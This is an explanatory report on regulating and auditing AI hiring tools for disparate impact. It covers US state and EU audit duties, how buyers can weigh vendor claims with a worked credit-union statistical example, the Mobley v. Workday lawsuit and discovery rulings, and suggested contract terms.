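| California | None, but testing can count as evidence | None set | Yes |
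| Illinois | None in general; a demographic report for some video interviews | Yearly for the report | Yes, but not in the report |
| New Jersey | None | None set | Yes |
| Colorado (2024 act as passed) | Impact assessment by the employer | Yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Yes |
| EU AI Act (from December 2, 2027) | Conformity assessment, then monitoring | Before sale, after a substantial modification, and throughout use | Yes, through EU discrimination law |

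California's employment regulations on automated decision systems took effect on October 1, 2025. They don't require a bias audit, but if an applicant sues, the relevant evidence includes whether the employer tested for bias, the quality, scope and recency of the tests, and what the employer did about the results. An employer that found a low impact ratio and ignored it could therefore be worse off in California than under New York's law. California also requires employers to keep data from these systems for four years, long enough to compare several hiring seasons.

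Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and has required them to tell applicants when they use AI. An older state law covers employers that rely solely on AI analysis of video interviews to decide whom to meet in person. They must report each year the race and ethnicity of applicants who do and don't get an in-person interview, and of those they hire. In December 2025, New Jersey's civil rights agency adopted disparate impact rules that cover automated hiring tools but don't set an audit schedule.

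Colorado's 2024 act came closest to requiring assessments both on a fixed schedule and after changes to a system. State lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and its requirements were still in dispute that spring, so employers should check which text is in force before relying on its schedule.

The EU AI Act imposes the broadest monitoring duties. Vendors will have to collect and analyze performance data for as long as their systems are in use. Employers will also have to monitor the systems and keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets no minimum impact ratio, so two equally diligent vendors could disagree about when to intervene.

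The calculation New York requires leaves out age. California, Illinois and New Jersey cover age but don't require a calculation, so an employer that hires in all four places could meet every scheduled duty without checking whether its tool rejects older applicants.

### Cheap, comparable and public, but soon out of date

The basic calculation in a yearly audit takes little time once the records exist, so even a small employer can afford it. A standard formula lets buyers compare tools, and publication lets outsiders check the work. Gerchick and colleagues could find random test data and missing applicants in the audits only because the law had made employers post them. A vendor's private monitoring may be much better, but outsiders can't check it.

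Audit results are less comparable in practice than in theory. More than half of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied contained a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group rate. Auditors had generally disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. Pooled data and different time periods also make audits harder to compare.

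The more serious objection is that New York's rule lets an audit stand for a year even if the vendor replaces the model. In the insurer's simulated year, an audit at the end of month six, just before the harmful update, would have reported a ratio of 0.98, and the insurer could have relied on that figure for another twelve months.

A yearly audit also can't replace the other tests. New York's required figures don't show whether a score is job-related, whether a fairer model exists, or whether changing an applicant's name would alter the result. An employer that treats a ratio above 0.8 as sufficient may stop investigating these questions. The audit would then be worse than a modest result with a list of what nobody tested.

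Some of the weaknesses would be easy to fix. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file every audit with a public agency, keep old reports online, and state the tool's version and the dates of the data in a standard format. A buyer could at least use the version number to check whether the audited model is the one on sale.

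## What a vendor can credibly show a buyer

A vendor's sales material may include an audit report and broader claims that the tool does not use race or sex, meets the four-fifths rule, has been validated, and is monitored. All of these claims can be true of a tool that would reject far more women than men at the buyer's own company. Before relying on any of them, the buyer needs to know what evidence the vendor has for it.

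### "The tool does not use race or sex"

Workday, a large recruiting software vendor that is defending a discrimination lawsuit, told HR Dive (2026) that its AI recruiting tools "are not trained to use — or even identify — protected characteristics." A vendor can support this kind of claim about a model's inputs by listing them all, including free text, and by using matched applications to show that names and similar cues don't affect the finished product's results. But a buyer may get only an assurance that the software deletes names.

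Even good evidence about inputs doesn't rule out a disparate impact, because other details can act as proxies for protected traits. In the Workday lawsuit, the lead plaintiff's résumé lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college. The plaintiffs allege that the tools use employment gaps and medical leave, which can indicate illness. Nobody has proved this. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing doubts that screening tools can reveal that an applicant has cancer or asthma.

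A vendor that never collects applicants' race or sex can truthfully say its tool doesn't use them, but it also lacks the data to show how often the tool rejects applicants from each group.

### "It passed an audit"

The buyer should ask for the full report, since a badge or one-page summary may omit which version of the tool, jobs and applicants the auditor examined. The buyer should also ask for a list of every audit the vendor has commissioned in the past three years, including unpublished ones. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is slightly below 0.8, so it has a 40 percent chance of passing any one audit. If the vendor commissions three audits on separate sets of applicants, the tool has a 78 percent chance (1 − 0.6³) of passing at least one.

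Even a complete set of good audits may leave out age, job-relatedness and the buyer's own cut-off.

### "It meets the four-fifths rule"

Suppose two vendors each report an impact ratio of 0.85 for women. One tested 40 men and 40 women, of whom 20 men and 17 women advanced. The other tested 4,000 of each, of whom 2,000 men and 1,700 women advanced. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true ratio is 0.53 to 1.37 for the first vendor and 0.81 to 0.89 for the second. Only the second vendor has good evidence that its ratio is above 0.8.

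The vendor should give these figures for each job and at several cut-offs, since the pymetrics averages hid disparities in individual jobs. Even then, the figures describe other employers' applicants, not the buyer's.

### "It is validated"

A vendor that claims its tool predicts job performance needs a study linking scores to performance in a particular job. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can rely on a vendor's study if, among other conditions, a job analysis shows that its own employees do substantially the same work as the people in the study. Promotional literature, testimonials and a product's reputation do not count as evidence of validity under the Guidelines.

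Larger studies estimate the correlation between scores and job performance more precisely. If a vendor reports a correlation of 0.30 among 50 employees, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.53. With 500 employees, the range is 0.22 to 0.38. A study showing only that a game measures attention, or that scores agree with recruiters' decisions, isn't enough to show that scores predict performance.

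### "It is monitored"

A vendor that monitors its product for disparities should be able to produce its log of checks and alarms, including false alarms. A screenshot of a dashboard doesn't show that the vendor runs these checks, and the routine monitoring that software companies do for crashes and slow responses doesn't test for bias.

The vendor may not have the data to monitor outcomes by group. Under Workday's standard contract, customers own their data, and a federal judge found in 2026 that Workday had no legal right to obtain customers' applicant records on demand. A buyer offered similar terms should ask whose outcomes the vendor monitors and where it gets the group labels.

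### The evidence file

The next table lists what a credible file would contain, separating what the vendor can show before a sale from what the buyer can learn only from its own hiring.

| Item | What the vendor can show before purchase | What only the employer's own hiring can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Product version and date | Versions and release dates of the scoring model, its instructions and any underlying language model | The settings and cut-off that recruiters use in practice |
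| Jobs covered | Each job tested, with its location and main tasks | How closely the employer's job matches them |
| Group counts and missing data | Applicants by sex, race and age band, and how many people without a label advanced | Who applies, and who skips the questions |
| Results by job | Impact ratios at several cut-offs, with a range for each | The ratio at the employer's cut-off, before and after recruiters decide |
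| Matched applications | Pairs tested, cues changed, decisions that changed, and changes between identical repeats | Whether the employer's questions and instructions alter the result |
| Validity | The full study, with its sample, performance measure and results by group | Whether high scorers do better work at this employer |
| Alternatives considered | Accuracy and impact ratio of each model compared, and why the vendor rejected the others | Whether another cut-off or fewer questions would reduce a disparity |
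| Known failures | Jobs, groups and file formats with poor results, and any corrections | Errors that recruiters and applicants report |
| Monitoring since the last change | Dates of checks, alarms, causes and retests | Changes in the employer's applicants or in how recruiters use scores |

An empty list of known failures is a reason for suspicion. Testing a tool on many jobs produces some false alarms even if the tool is unbiased, so a vendor that reports no alarms has probably run few tests or left out some results.

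Before signing a contract, a buyer can run last year's applications through the product, without using the scores in hiring decisions, and compare the groups' selection rates at the cut-off it plans to use. This costs little, but the buyer should first check that privacy law and its notices to applicants allow it.

### A buyer with 300 applicants a year

Suppose a credit union receives 300 applications a year for customer service jobs, half from men and half from women. In its first year with a screening tool, 75 men and 63 women advance. The women's rate is 0.84 times the men's and z is 1.4, so chance could easily explain the gap.

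To put a range around the ratio, the credit union works with its natural logarithm and calculates the variance due to chance:

*variance = 1/75 − 1/150 + 1/63 − 1/150 = 0.0159*

The square root is 0.126. Adding and subtracting 1.96 times that figure, then converting back from logarithms, gives a range of 0.66 to 1.08. The local data are therefore compatible with both a serious disparity against women and a small advantage for them.

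The vendor supplies separate results for 40 other employers that use the same version for similar jobs. Their average ratio is 0.90. After allowing for chance, the ratios vary between employers with a standard deviation of 0.10 on the log scale, so a typical new customer could expect a ratio between 0.74 and 1.09.

The credit union can combine the two sources by weighting each according to how precisely it predicts the credit union's own ratio. The vendor's evidence gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.10², or 100, and the local data get 1 ÷ 0.0159, or 63:

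*logarithm of combined ratio = (100 × ln 0.90 + 63 × ln 0.84) ÷ 163*

This gives a ratio of 0.88. In the second year, another 76 of 150 men and 57 of 150 women advance.

| Evidence | Women's rate ÷ men's | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's other customers | 0.90 | 0.74–1.09 |
| Local data, first year | 0.84 | 0.66–1.08 |
| Combined, first year | 0.88 | 0.75–1.02 |
| Local data, both years | 0.79 | 0.66–0.95 |
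| Combined, both years | 0.84 | 0.74–0.96 |

After one year, the credit union has no strong evidence of a disparity, but it can't rule one out. After two years, a disparity is likely, though the true ratio may well be above 0.8. The local z is now 2.5, above the 2.24 needed when an employer plans two checks. The credit union should ask the vendor to look for the cause and should test other cut-offs on its saved scores.

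The calculation requires knowing how much results vary between customers. If the standard deviation were 0.20 instead of 0.10, the vendor's evidence would have a weight of 25, and the combined range after one year would widen to between 0.70 and 1.06. Many vendors will offer only an overall average, perhaps from 40,000 applicants. If the credit union added its own 300 applicants to that total, the result would stay close to 0.90 whatever its own results were.

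A buyer should not combine its own data with data from the vendor's other customers if the vendor selected its most favorable customers, or if those customers used another version of the tool or a very different cut-off. In those cases, the buyer's own data are the better guide, even if they are sparse.

Disparate impact is harder to measure in small groups. If 12 of 30 Black applicants and 120 of 240 White applicants advance, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.51 to 1.26. Even after several years, the credit union would have to rely heavily on the vendor's results for similar jobs and on tests that run matched applications through the system with the credit union's own settings.

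### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit against Workday shows how hard it can be for outsiders to get this kind of evidence. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. He allegedly submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Workday denies wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether its tools discriminate.

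The first major question was whether applicants could sue a vendor. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include its agents. Judge Rita Lin reasoned in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) that a vendor can be liable as an agent if employers delegate a traditional hiring function to it, such as rejecting applicants. She asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that employers would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin concluded that, without agent liability, it appeared no one would be liable for that discrimination.

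Lin rejected a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency. She also dismissed the intentional discrimination claims, leaving disparate impact, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She assumed Mobley's factual allegations were true, as courts do at that stage. His rejections alone could not prove a disparate impact, because one person's record contains no comparison between groups.

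In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a group, called a collective. Workday had argued that the group had no members because the company doesn't recommend applicants. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) cites Workday's own description of its Candidate Skills Match tool, which labels applicants' skills "strong," "good," "fair" or "low" for a job. The order was preliminary and used a low standard of proof. In July, Lin extended the group to people scored by tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had acquired in 2024.

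On March 6, 2026, Lin ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. Workday had argued that Congress tried and failed to amend the Act to cover such claims, and that two federal appeals courts, in Chicago and Atlanta, had already ruled that the Act doesn't allow them. An applicant's right to bring such a claim can therefore depend on where the case is heard. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal immediately.

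The March ruling also dismissed the California claims and one plaintiff's physical disability claim, but let the plaintiffs revise them. On June 22, Lin allowed the revised claims to proceed, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The plaintiffs had added that Workday develops and operates its tools from its California headquarters, and that hiring algorithms can infer illness from patterns such as medical leave. Lin removed a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory that Workday was liable because it used the tools to hire its own staff. The plaintiffs didn't have permission to add either.

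In September, the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Citing a Workday witness, they said that people submitted more than 356 million applications through its recruiting software in 2024, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On November 10, Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes its arguments:

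- Workday is a software vendor and made none of the hiring decisions.
- Two different companies built the three challenged features, and each customer chooses whether to use them and how to configure them.
- For the overwhelming majority of people in the collective, there is no evidence that the features scored or screened them.
- Applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

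The same tool can have a disparate impact at one employer and not at another, so differences between products and settings are a serious objection to treating all these applicants as one group. Comparing outcomes is much weaker evidence, because most job applications end in rejection or silence anywhere. The question is whether that happens substantially more often to one group.

Workday also pointed out that the plaintiffs' expert had not analyzed age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Almost four years after Mobley sued, there was still not enough in the public record to tell whether the tools disadvantaged older applicants. Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for March 9, 2027.

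### Test results that outsiders can't see

On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied the plaintiffs' requests for Workday's bias tests and its customers' applicant data.

Beeler found that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data. Favro's *AI Governance* reports that Workday's contract lets it disclose customer information when the law requires, but customers can go to court to stop the disclosure. The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed some of those customers, who replied that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Beeler encouraged the parties to work together on a solution.

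Beeler considered the bias tests relevant but ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the data, code and results. Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, and the company had given access only to people who needed the tests for that purpose. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, an analysis by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, explains that she relied on an earlier case about statistics. In that case, the raw data were not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyze it were.

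The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet" and by giving some test data to an outside auditor. Beeler disagreed, but she ordered Workday to hand over its own workforce reports because it uses the same AI tools to hire its staff. Lin left the ruling in place on June 24.

Workday told ITPro that it "rigorously" tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups (*‘The claims in the suit are false’*). That may be true, but buyers can't use the privileged tests to verify it. A vendor can test extensively, advertise that it does so, and keep every result secret. A company's lawyers have reason to protect good and bad results alike, so the secrecy is not evidence of a bad result.

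More vendors may now arrange their testing this way, since the law firm Houston Harbaugh recommends Workday's approach as a "roadmap" for other companies. The ruling does not bind other courts, though. The firm warns that routine compliance tests probably won't qualify for the privilege, and that a company risks losing the privilege by citing favorable results in its defense.

### Why vendors withhold evidence

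Vendors have legitimate reasons to limit what they disclose, since a detailed account of how a model scores résumés could help competitors copy it or applicants manipulate it. But most buyers need results rather than source code. When a question can be answered only from the code, an independent expert can inspect it under a confidentiality agreement and report the findings. The outside audit of pymetrics worked much like this, and the auditors still published their conclusions.

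Results for very small groups can identify individuals, and the underlying records may belong to the vendor's other customers. The vendor can remove customers' names and combine data from several periods when a group is too small to report. If those customers agree, an independent analyst can run the calculations inside the vendor's system, so that only totals leave it.

Litigation risk is the hardest concern to address. A confidentiality agreement may keep a poor result from competitors, but a court can still order the vendor or the buyer to produce it. Showing privileged tests to a customer would usually end the privilege. Houston Harbaugh advises companies to separate testing for legal advice from testing for regulatory compliance. A vendor could likewise run a separate set of tests, planned from the start for customers to see. The results might later be used against the vendor, but without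 them buyers would have to rely on its unsupported claims.

The buyer also takes on some risk, because it is harder to defend using a tool after seeing a poor result. It therefore makes sense for both sides to agree in advance what will happen if a test goes badly.

### Contract terms

The discovery ruling depended almost entirely on the wording of Workday's contract, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The firm advises employers to negotiate rights to their own applicant and scoring data, access to bias test results, and the vendor's duties in litigation. Depending on the product, a contract could include these terms:

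- Data access: The employer can export every application, score, recommendation, cut-off and model version at any time, and for four years after the decision. The contract also says who will respond to a subpoena, so that the employer and vendor can't each refer the plaintiff to the other.
- Notice of model changes: The vendor gives 30 days' notice before changing the model, its instructions or the underlying language model, and keeps the old version available for 90 days for comparison. If a language model's developer gives less notice, the vendor passes it on within one business day.
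- Disclosure of test results: The vendor updates the evidence file every year and after every change, including tests with poor results. The employer may submit invented applications to the live product, even if the standard terms prohibit customers from testing it.
- Retesting: Before a new version scores live applicants, the vendor runs the employer's recent applications through both versions and reports the differences by group and job. An independent tester can repeat the work under confidentiality.
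- Right to suspend use: The employer can turn off scoring immediately, without a penalty or loss of its other recruiting software, if it finds a disparity or an undisclosed change. The vendor must help find the cause and can't require the employer to resume scoring before a retest.

Some vendors may instead offer to guarantee that the tool complies with discrimination law, or to pay the employer's legal costs if an applicant sues. Those promises can be valuable, but they compensate the employer after something has gone wrong and are not evidence of how the tool treats applicants.

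A credit union with 300 applicants a year won't have the bargaining power of a national bank. It should ask first for the ability to export its data and turn off the scoring, so that it can run its own tests and act on the results. Neither request should be unusual. Workday says its customers can already enable, disable or ignore its AI features. With only about six applications a week, the credit union's recruiters could read every one themselves while the tool was off.
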